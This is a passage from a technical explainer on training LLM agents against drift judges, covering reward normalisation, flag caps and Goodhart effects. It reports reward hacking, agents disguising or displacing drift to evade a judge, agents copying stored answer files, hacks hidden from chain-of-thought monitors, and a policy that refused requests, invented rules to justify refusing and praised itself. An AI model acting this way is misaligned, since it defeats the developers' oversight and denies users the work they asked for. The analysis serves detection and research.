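The mixed group also shows that a flagged success can rank above an honest failure. *hacktrace* (2026), which trained coding models with a penalty for detected shortcuts, points out that this can happen whenever λ is 1 or less. That order is clearly wrong for cheating but more defensible for memory drift, since an agent that wrote a bad note but answered correctly may have served the user better than one that kept good notes and answered incorrectly.

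El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a system whose reward depends on a judge in this way. It is a small model that inspects the record of another agent that has strayed from its task, and decides whether to roll the agent back to an earlier step or call a human. The drift here is from the task rather than in memory. The reward is a weighted sum of nine parts,

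$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\, r_k$$

of which eight check form, such as valid formatting and length. The ninth is a judge's score, with a weight of 1.0, for whether the reasoning is grounded in the record. After GRPO training, the judge's average score for one model rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

Part of that rise could have come from the system learning what the judge scores highly, but the system also did better on a test that didn't use the judge. A malicious instruction reduced an agent's score on a set of app-based tasks from 35.3% to zero. The score recovered to 27.5% with the trained model's help but stayed at zero with the untrained model's.

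El Hamraoui and colleagues write that group normalisation absorbs the scale of the judge's scores, so the balancing needs only one weight. The calculation above suggests that this weight becomes less meaningful as training goes on, because once all the rollouts in a group pass the form checks equally well, the judge's scores alone set the advantages. El Hamraoui and colleagues do name the resulting risk that the policy may learn habits of style that the judge scores too highly, such as wordy but plausible reasoning. Normalisation removes a general shift in the judge's scores but not a systematic bias in which outputs it favours, and they recommend auditing the scores during training. Consistent with this concern, their trained model's reasoning grew slightly longer, which lowered its length reward, and they attribute this to the judge's preference for richer reasoning.

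### Normalising success and flags separately

One solution is to normalise each reward before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this for training with several rewards. Applied to success and flags, their method gives

$$A = \frac{S - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)} - \lambda\,\frac{F - \mathrm{mean}(F)}{\mathrm{std}(F)}$$

followed by a rescaling across the whole batch, which covers many tasks. When all the rollouts succeed, the success term is zero and a flagged rollout gets −1.73λ before the rescaling. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 now makes the penalty ten times smaller relative to the success signal in other groups.

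Liu and colleagues compared separate normalisation with ordinary GRPO on several tasks. When they trained a small model to call software tools, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of outputs in the correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. They also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which stops λ from cancelling, but none of the resulting model's outputs were in the correct format.

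A drawback of separate normalisation is that it magnifies rare flags. If the judge flags two of eight rollouts, each flagged rollout gets −1.73λ, but if it flags only one, that rollout gets −2.65λ. Flags become rare once the policy has mostly stopped drifting, and by then a larger share of them are mistakes.

A working λ also doesn't guarantee the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and stay under a length limit. The model first learned to stay under the limit, which was easier, and its accuracy fell early in training as its answers got shorter. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often it broke the limit, and only a reduction to 0.25 made a clear difference. If satisfying a judge is easier than doing the task, reducing λ may have similarly little effect.

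### Paying for one thing only when the other holds

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can make one reward depend on the other. The strictest version pays for success only when there is no flag:

$$R = S\,(1 - F)$$

A flagged success then earns the same as a failure. If success and flags are independent, carrying on earns 0.455 in the four-strategy example, repair 0.618, evasion 0.651 and keeping no notes 0.30, so evasion still earns the most. Repair would overtake it if the judge flagged more than about 22% of evasive drift. This rule does avoid one fault of the combined reward, which trains the policy to avoid flags even when every rollout in a group fails.

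Some developers reach a similar rule by setting a minimum reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a mathematics problem that subtracts 0.3 when a judge flags circular reasoning and 0.5 for a missing answer format, but never goes below zero. With this floor, the combined reward is max(0, S − λF), which equals S(1 − F) for any λ of 1 or more. Raising λ further has no effect, so setting it between 2.5 and 7 no longer makes repair the best option.

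The dependence can also be reversed, so that good process earns a bonus only when the answer is right. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends this after a training run in which bonuses for good behaviour kept raising the reward while accuracy fell. It argues that reweighting the reward terms would only move the problem elsewhere, because the model could still collect the bonuses without solving the task.

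*H$^2$R* (2026) tested the idea on mathematics. A correct answer received 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for good intermediate steps, and a wrong answer received nothing. Accuracy was 45.65%, compared with 39.13% when wrong answers could also receive credit for their steps. With that credit, 34.2% of wrong answers had high process scores, compared with none without it. Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they gave the length bonus only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, accuracy on a hard set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

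These results support withholding a bonus from wrong answers, but not cancelling the whole reward when a flag appears. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tried something close to that in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a driving simulation where any collision or other violation reduced the reward to zero. The policy's score on a combined measure of safety and progress fell from 0.651 before reinforcement learning to 0.612 after it. They attribute the drop to the loss of useful feedback, since a drive with one small violation earned no more than a disastrous one. In the four-strategy example, cancelling the reward would leave about a third of the agent's initial successes unrewarded.

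### Charging for each step

Penalising each flagged memory update ties the penalty to the bad step, but it also makes false flags more harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean updates, an agent that makes 40 of them has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. An agent that updates its notes half as often halves its expected penalty, so it has an incentive to write less. Dividing the penalty by the number of updates removes that incentive, but the agent can then reduce the penalty for a bad update by adding many trivial ones.

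A scoring rule that needs no judge avoids false flags of this sort. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, trained an agent that reads long documents in pieces and rewrites its notes after each. They rewarded every rewrite by how much it changed the recall of the correct answer:

$$r_t = \mathrm{recall}(m_t, y) - \mathrm{recall}(m_{t-1}, y)$$

where m_t is the memory after step t, y is the correct answer, and recall is the share of the answer's words that the memory contains. If the answer is "four to six months" and a rewrite turns "months" into "years", recall falls from 1 to 0.75 and that rewrite earns −0.25. Over a whole run the changes add up to the final recall, so the agent gains nothing by deleting a fact and writing it back.

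However, the rule needs a known answer and checks only the facts in that answer. It also counts words without checking their meaning, so a note that contains the right words in a false sentence gets full credit.

Shi and colleagues compare each rewrite with the other rollouts' rewrites at the same step, and subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. They then mix the two signals:

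$$A_t = \alpha\,A_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{step},t}$$

The step signal also includes smaller rewards for useful searches of old notes and for correct formatting. With 6,400 documents to read, accuracy was 63.3% when only the answer counted (α = 1), 66.1% at α = 0.8, and 52.0% at α = 0.2. A modest reward for good notes raised accuracy, but a dominant one lowered it considerably, even though there was no judge for the agent to mislead.

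*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar problem with a judge that scored each turn of a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on the judge's score, the score rose while the quality of the finished edits fell, and the system cut off 44.1% of rollouts before they finished, compared with 0.3% with result-only training. Using the judge to guide only early training, by reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, brought the agent back level with result-only training on most tasks and ahead of it on one.

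### Capping the flag rate

A developer may find it easier to say how many flags are acceptable than what each should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises success subject to a limit κ on the flag rate, and adjusts λ automatically:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; E[S] - \lambda\,\big(E[F] - \kappa\big)$$

Here π is the policy. The algorithm raises λ when the flag rate is above κ and lowers λ when it is below. Lambert describes a similar method from the first work on training language models with human feedback. That method adjusted the penalty for moving away from the original model by up to 2% per update, to keep the distance from the original model near a target.

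Girgis and colleagues adapted the method to GRPO and ran into the cancellation of λ again. They show that when rewards and penalties are added before normalisation, the weight that actually applies is

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_R}$$

where σ_F is the standard deviation of the flags in the group and σ_R that of the combined reward. When every rollout succeeds, σ_R equals λσ_F, so the effective weight is 1 whatever λ is. An algorithm that adjusts λ in response to the flag rate is then turning a dial that is partly disconnected.

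They compared this with normalising each part separately. In a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava in at most 1% of cases, adding the parts before normalising drove violations almost to zero even though λ was small. With separate normalisation, the agent used its 1% allowance. In the driving simulation, the score was 0.774 with separate normalisation and 0.743 without. On school mathematics problems, where they set minimum rates for correctness and format and rewarded brevity, a 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right with separate normalisation and 73.1% without.

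In these experiments, programs checked for violations such as a collision or a badly formatted answer. The experiments show that the method can hold a measured rate near its target, but they don't test whether a policy would meet the target by misleading a judge.

The four-strategy example suggests that it might. A 10% cap on the flag rate allows repair, evasion and keeping no notes, and evasion succeeds most often. At 6%, the best policy repairs its notes in half of its rollouts and evades in the other half, for a success rate of 67.5%. At 4%, it repairs in 80% and keeps no notes in the other 20%, and success falls to 58%. Only a cap of exactly 5%, the judge's false-positive rate on clean work, makes it best to repair in every rollout. If the judge flagged evasive drift less often than clean work, no cap would make repair the best choice, because evasion would succeed more often and be flagged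 less.

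## Four ways Goodhart's law acts on a judge's flag

Evasion was worthwhile in the four-strategy example because the judge's true-positive rate fell from 80% to 10% when the notes changed. Central banks met a similar problem in the 1970s. They had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a stable statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line, but it became known as Goodhart's law.

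*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four kinds of effect (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which often occur together. For a drift penalty, the goal is a memory that matches what the agent observed, and the proxy is a low flag rate.

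### Regressional: selecting the judge's misses

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A rollout can go unflagged because its notes are accurate or because the judge missed the drift, and selecting for unflagged rollouts favours both kinds.

The judge left 875 of the earlier 1,000 rollouts unflagged. If training could reproduce only those, the flag rate would fall to zero, but 20 of the 875 (2.3%) would still contain drift. Selecting them would therefore reduce drift from 10% to 2.3%, a smaller improvement than the zero flag rate suggests.

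Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for judges that return a score. If the score is the true quality G plus an independent error Z, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of any apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, more selection never makes the true result worse.

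That reassurance depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of further optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution. Further optimisation can be useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form), and harm is more likely when the tail is long. A yes-or-no flag can't produce an enormous score, but some of the faults it misses can do far more damage than others.

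### Extremal: notes unlike those the judge was tested on

In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a developer validates the drift judge on notes written in full sentences. The penalty then favours shorter notes, because they contain less for the judge to flag, and after enough training the agent writes in dense abbreviations. The judge may flag far less of the drift in these notes than the 80% measured at the start.

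Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The judge may apply a rough rule, such as treating precise figures as a sign of care, that works for ordinary notes but fails for unusual ones. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, for example if the notes grew too long for the judge's context and it read only part of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind can change behaviour sharply with little or no warning.

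A judge's measured accuracy may not hold on new data, even when no policy is training against the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running systems in which a language model rewrites prompts to raise a judge's score. One of the judges rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories, its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of them, but with the same prompt they matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the gap could come from the labels, because senior engineers rated the 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate their ratings labelled the other 39.

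### Causal: a sign of drift that changes alone

The causal kind arises when intervening in a system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Sales of rings in April may predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve little, because people can marry and have children without rings.

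A drift judge can rely on a sign of this sort. An agent that reopens the killifish article before rewriting the lifespan will usually get the figure right, and it may also record the page number. Page numbers then tend to appear in accurate notes, and the judge may treat a missing one as evidence of drift. If the agent starts adding page numbers without reopening the article, the judge will flag fewer notes even though the drift continues. Unlike in the extremal kind, these notes can look just like the ones in the validation set.

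If the agent reopened the article more often, its notes would become more accurate and more of them would have page numbers, because reopening the article causes both. Page numbers would still become less useful for telling good notes from bad, since nearly all notes would have them.

Wahi describes a real case in which only the sign changed. An agent reviewed documents for compliance problems, and a judge that gave a lot of weight to certain keywords decided whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. An optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation contained those keywords, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The optimiser edited a prompt rather than training the model's parameters, but it followed a judge's score in much the same way.

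### Adversarial: outputs fitted to one judge

In the adversarial kind, an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed history of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. Penalising flags is similar because the developer gives the agent an incentive tied to the measure, and the agent's behaviour then changes what the measure detects.

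For a drift judge, this would mean that the agent's notes contain material that doesn't help with the task but changes this particular judge's verdict, such as assurances that the notes are accurate. Another judge might flag the same notes.

The regressional and extremal kinds need only selection, as when GRPO reinforces whichever rollouts went unflagged. The causal kind also needs something to alter the sign the judge relies on, which random variation in the policy's writing can do. Only the adversarial kind needs a second agent with its own goal. Even this agent doesn't need an internal model of what the judge looks for, because training can build up wording that the judge doesn't flag, one rewarded variation at a time. A policy that does have such a model can work out what wording would go unflagged before training has rewarded it.

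Two of Wahi's incidents show the difference. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken prompt. Selection alone explains that result. In another incident, agents reviewing contracts used information about how they would be graded. They found stored files with the expected answers and copied them, and one agent's written reasoning referred to the expected answer explicitly. They passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without access to the files.

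### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of what happens as optimisation continues. Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout training, so they used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's preferences. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores the gold model gave the policies' answers.

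They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to outputs. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α reflects the initial gain and β how strongly further optimisation erodes it. The gold score rises, peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and is back at its starting level by the time d is about 2.7 times as large. The smaller model's score goes on rising throughout.

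Gao and colleagues attribute the early shortfall between the two scores to the regressional kind, and expect the extremal kind to be mainly responsible for the later decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early, and gave no better gold score at a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears when developers train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

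Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the curve might not hold for stronger ones.

### Training against judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a similar design with language models as judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's reasoning.

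They then used GRPO to train three small policies on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded the trained policies on 1,000 new requests.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ended in severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a marking guide for each request | 89.7 | Ended in reward hacking |
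| 4B, reasoning, without access to the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Ended in reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

(B stands for billions of parameters. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, multiplied by 100.)

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of policy quality. The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B reasoning judge did, but it produced worse policies.

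The policies trained on reasoning judges looked much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the highest-scoring policy, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy declined the request, invented a rule that justified declining, and praised its own response. The gold judge consistently rewarded this pattern, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

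The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above the 85.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on harder prompts, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2% on them, again by misleading the judge.

Judges that learned from the gold judge's reasoning may have inherited its weaknesses, which would explain why outputs that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A second judge is therefore weak protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses, even when it is a stronger model from another developer.

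The result is a warning about drift penalties but not a direct test of them. The judge's score was the entire reward, so a policy could earn the maximum without doing the task. Under the combined reward, an agent that declined to answer the killifish question would lose the reward for success. A drift judge can also compare each note with the article, and agreement with the article should be harder to fake than general quality. Only the Llama policies reached the very high scores, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model accounts for the difference.

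### Why random errors do less harm than patterned ones

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of drifting rollouts, giving them a true-positive rate of 80%. The first misses them at random, while the second catches all drift except in notes written in a particular format, which 20% of drifting rollouts use. Switching to that format lets the agent avoid the second judge's penalty but makes no difference with the first. If each round of training multiplied the odds of that format among drifting rollouts by 1.5, its share would rise from 20% to 94% in ten rounds, and the second judge's true-positive rate would fall to 6%.

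Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors affect GRPO when the judge's verdict is the whole reward. Let p be the share of bad outputs, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

For a drift judge, J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The other terms are positive, so the sign of J determines whether bad outputs become rarer or more common. As long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. In an experiment that trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

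The model uses one error rate for all bad outputs and another for all good ones. If the patterned judge flags 5% of clean work, its overall J starts at 0.75, but J is −0.05 for drift in the format it can't read, so training favours drifting in that format over clean work. J therefore has to be positive for every way of drifting the policy might adopt, and an average over today's rollouts can't establish that.

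Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and measured it on 90 others. In the main experiment they inverted the results of all the rollouts in a group with probability p, drawing afresh each time. Inverting the rewards reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is

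$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.2, the update still points the right way on average, at 60% of its strength. This figure is approximate because GRPO limits the size of an update. The final score was within one percentage point of the error-free 89.0% at error rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is wider than these gaps, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

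A judge is more likely to misread one rollout than to invert a whole group, and misreading one can change the ranking within the group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% without errors and 89.1% with whole-group inversion. They ran the individual version only twice, but the results suggest that the headline tolerance is somewhat optimistic for a judge that assesses each rollout separately.

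Plesner and colleagues also replaced the real tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score had fallen to 65.2% by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each judge had only one run, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. The controlled experiments can't separate these effects either, because redrawing the errors each time leaves the policy no consistent error to learn.

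The drift judge that Fan and colleagues tested seems to make both random and systematic errors. Averaging several passes would reduce the variation between runs. But if the judge consistently mistakes wrongly formatted answers for drift, more passes will repeat the mistake, and a policy can learn to avoid the flag by changing the format of its answers.

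## What a falling flag rate can mean

An agent that escapes flags by changing the format of its answers has a lower flag rate, but it drifts as much as before. Other changes can produce the same falling curve. Suppose the killifish agent's flag rate drops from 35% to a few per cent during training. Any of the following could explain it:

- **Repair.** The agent's notes now match what it read, for instance because it reopens the article before it rewrites a figure.
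- **Avoidance.** The agent stops doing the thing that the judge can flag. It takes hardly any notes, or takes notes without figures.
- **Disguise.** The drift stays and its trace changes. The agent still works from a lifespan of four to six years, but its notes put this in a form that the judge doesn't recognise as a mismatch.
- **Displacement.** The fault moves to where the judge doesn't look. The notes give months, but the agent takes its figures from a separate file that gives years.
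- **Collapse.** The outputs become useless but contain nothing to flag. Every note is the same empty sentence, and the answers are wrong.

Disguise and displacement are forms of evasion, because the agent keeps working from wrong information. Avoidance and collapse may literally remove the drift, but they also remove the work the notes were for. Each of the four needs its own test to distinguish it from repair.

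| Outcome | Test | After repair | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Check the notes against a fixed list of facts that the task needs | Fewer facts are wrong and no more are missing | Many more facts are missing |
| Disguise | Restate each note in a standard form and compare it with the source | Mismatches are rare | Mismatches are as common as before |
| Displacement | Change a figure in the notes and the source, then rerun the agent | The answer follows the change | The answer ignores the change |
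| Collapse | Measure task success without the judge | Success roughly holds or rises | Success falls sharply |

### Why the training judge cannot settle it

In the four-strategy example, repair brought the flag rate down to 5% and evasion to 7%. In a sample of 200 rollouts, that means about 10 flags against 14, a gap that chance could easily produce. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't explain it. If the judge flagged evasive drift at 5%, its rate for clean work, instead of 10%, both strategies would have a flag rate of 5%.

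The two strategies differ much more in the rollouts that the judge passes. These are the numbers for 1,000 rollouts, with the same invented rates as before:

| | Flagged, drifting | Flagged, clean | Unflagged, drifting | Unflagged, clean | Expected drift in 200 unflagged rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 320 | 30 | 80 | 570 | 25 |
| After repair | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 |
| After evasion | 40 | 30 | 360 | 570 | 77 |

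An auditor who compared the notes with the articles in 200 unflagged rollouts would find drift in about 77 of them if training had taught the agent to evade the judge, and in none if training had removed the drift. The training judge can't do this audit because it has already passed all of those rollouts.

An imperfect auditor can still distinguish evasion from repair. One who caught 80% of the drift and wrongly reported it in 5% of clean rollouts would count about 68 cases after evasion and 10 after repair. Even a perfect audit that found nothing would leave some doubt, because zero cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

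Checking only the flagged rollouts would be misleading. Before training, 320 of the 350 flags are correct (91%). After evasion, 40 of 70 are correct (57%), and after repair, none are. From these figures, a developer would conclude that the judge had got worse in both runs, and that it had declined more in the repair run, where the training worked.

An audit of both groups gives an estimate of the overall drift rate,

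$$d = q\,a_F + (1-q)\,a_U$$

where q is the flag rate and a_F and a_U are the shares of flagged and unflagged rollouts in which the auditor finds drift. After evasion this is 0.07 × 0.57 + 0.93 × 0.39 = 0.40, the same rate as before training. The estimate still can't separate repair from avoidance, and it will miss drift in a file that the auditor never opens.

### Avoidance

If drift is counted per rollout, writing fewer notes can lower the flag rate as much as writing more accurate ones. Suppose the agent writes 20 notes in each rollout and each note has a 2% chance of drifting. About 33% of rollouts then contain at least one drifted note. If the agent writes only five notes, each with the same 2% chance, the share falls to about 10%. It would also fall to about 10% if the agent still wrote 20 notes but each had only a 0.5% chance of drifting.

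The error rate per note distinguishes these two, but an agent can lower that rate too, by dropping the notes it tends to get wrong. The test therefore uses a fixed list of facts, which the developer draws up from the articles in advance.

The MEM1 agent, which keeps a single internal state instead of a growing context, went through a phase in training that looks like avoidance. Zhou and colleagues rewarded it for each exactly correct answer to a pair of questions. They gave no separate reward for format, but an answer with faulty formatting scored zero. For the first 50 training steps, the agent often broke the format, and only about 55% of its actions were valid. Its formatting then improved, and the reward rose with it.

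By around step 150, the number of searches was dropping sharply while the reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent was searching less to avoid format errors, since every search is another chance to make one. Until step 200, it produced well-formed answers based on too little information. Searches then recovered and the reward rose faster. A developer who stopped the run at step 180 would have seen a rising share of valid actions, but the agent would have been searching much less than before.

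This explanation is based on the training curves, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test it with an intervention. The recovery is easier to explain. The agent could answer more questions by searching, so the reward for correct answers eventually favoured searching again. A drift penalty would make such a recovery less certain, because every extra note would risk a false flag.

In a separate run, Zhou and colleagues penalised format errors directly. If a turn had the wrong tags, it ended at once and the agent lost one point. This agent learned faster, but its final score on two-question tasks was 0.466 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.709 without the penalty. It also wrote less, and its context peaked at about 515 tokens instead of 640. A program can check tags exactly, so disguised errors can hardly explain the result. The agent learned the correct format but did worse at research, which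 Zhou and colleagues tentatively attribute to reduced exploration.

Agents can also stop seeking information when there is no penalty. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, rewarded agents only for the final result. In one task, the agent questions a simulated patient before it answers a medical question. They counted how many new clinical facts each question to the patient drew out. The reward rose during training, but the agent's information-gathering did not improve and at times got worse.

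Replacing every patient reply with "Unknown" tested how much the agent used the replies. The untrained agent's score fell by 10.75 points, from 41.25 to 30.50. The trained agent's score fell by only 5.5 points, from 61.00 to 55.50, so the replies had less influence on its decisions. The trained agent also held to its initial judgement more firmly, with a measure of consistency rising from 78.7 to 92.8.

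Zou and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses that sustain each other. An agent that makes poor use of replies gains little from a good question, so training does little to reinforce good questions. Poor questions then give the agent little useful evidence to learn from. They tested the first part of this explanation by keeping the agent's questions the same and having a fixed rule or a stronger model interpret the replies. How informative the questions were then correlated much more strongly with the reward.

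Not all of the change was harmful. The trained agent did better with no replies than the untrained agent did with them, perhaps because it had learned to make better use of the case description it receives at the start. The experiment mainly gives developers who penalise drift a reason to train a comparison agent without the penalty. If both agents stop taking notes, the penalty isn't the cause. The "Unknown" test can also be applied to notes. Blanking them should make an agent that relies on them succeed much less often, and if this effect shrinks during training, that is a sign that the agent relies on them less.

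### Disguise, and a training accident at Google

When training changes only how the drift is worded, the auditor has to compare the content of the notes without being influenced by the wording. One way is to have a different model extract each claim into a fixed form, such as species, quantity and unit, and have a program compare the result with the article. If mismatches are as common as before training, only how the notes are written has changed.

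A falling flag rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is disguising the flagged behaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that adding a monitor of a model's written reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when the optimisation was light.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a less encouraging case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,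 which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The 61% fall was in how often certain terms appeared, not in the number of shortcuts. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks, not of all rollouts, so they don't give the total number of hacks either. The best evidence suggests that the total rose, because solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The table shows what the shares would imply for every 1,000 hacks at the start, under different assumptions about the total.

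| | All hacks | Mentioned in the reasoning | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 1,000 | 888 | 112 |
| End, if the total stayed the same | 1,000 | 636 | 364 |
| End, if the total rose by 26% | 1,260 | 801 | 459 |
| End, if mentioned hacks fell by 61% | 545 | 346 | 198 |

Silent hacks increase in every case. They would have decreased only if total hacking had fallen by more than 69%, which is unlikely given how the solutions changed. It is less certain whether total hacking rose, because the solutions' features are an indirect sign of hacking.

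This is displacement if the judge reads only the reasoning, because the shortcuts continue in the solutions. If the judge reads both, it is closer to disguise, because the agent has stopped discussing the shortcut openly but still takes it where the judge can see. Finding either one requires examining the solutions with a measure outside the reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to every kind of training on reasoning. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes a framework for analysing when developers can optimise written reasoning without making it much harder to understand.

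One small run can't show how strongly other models would be affected. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so the effect could well be weaker in other models.

A penalty on notes does not avoid the problem in agents whose notes and reasoning are the same text. The MEM1 agent's internal state, for example, holds both its memory and its reasoning, so penalising drift in that state would also penalise what the agent writes as it thinks.

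Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar accidents involving the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning. It points out that misleading reasoning may lead someone who sees a model behave badly to conclude wrongly that the behaviour was unintentional. Later models that learn from such reasoning could also inherit some of the concealment. In a drift audit, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a wrong figure as accidental because the reasoning around it looked careful.

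### Displacement between the parts of a system

A system can also produce the right answers while one of its parts has stopped doing its job. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) call this "role drift". They trained systems in which several models share a task, rewarding only the final answer. The experiments used no judge and no penalty for flags, so they show how work can shift unnoticed, but not that a penalty causes the shift.

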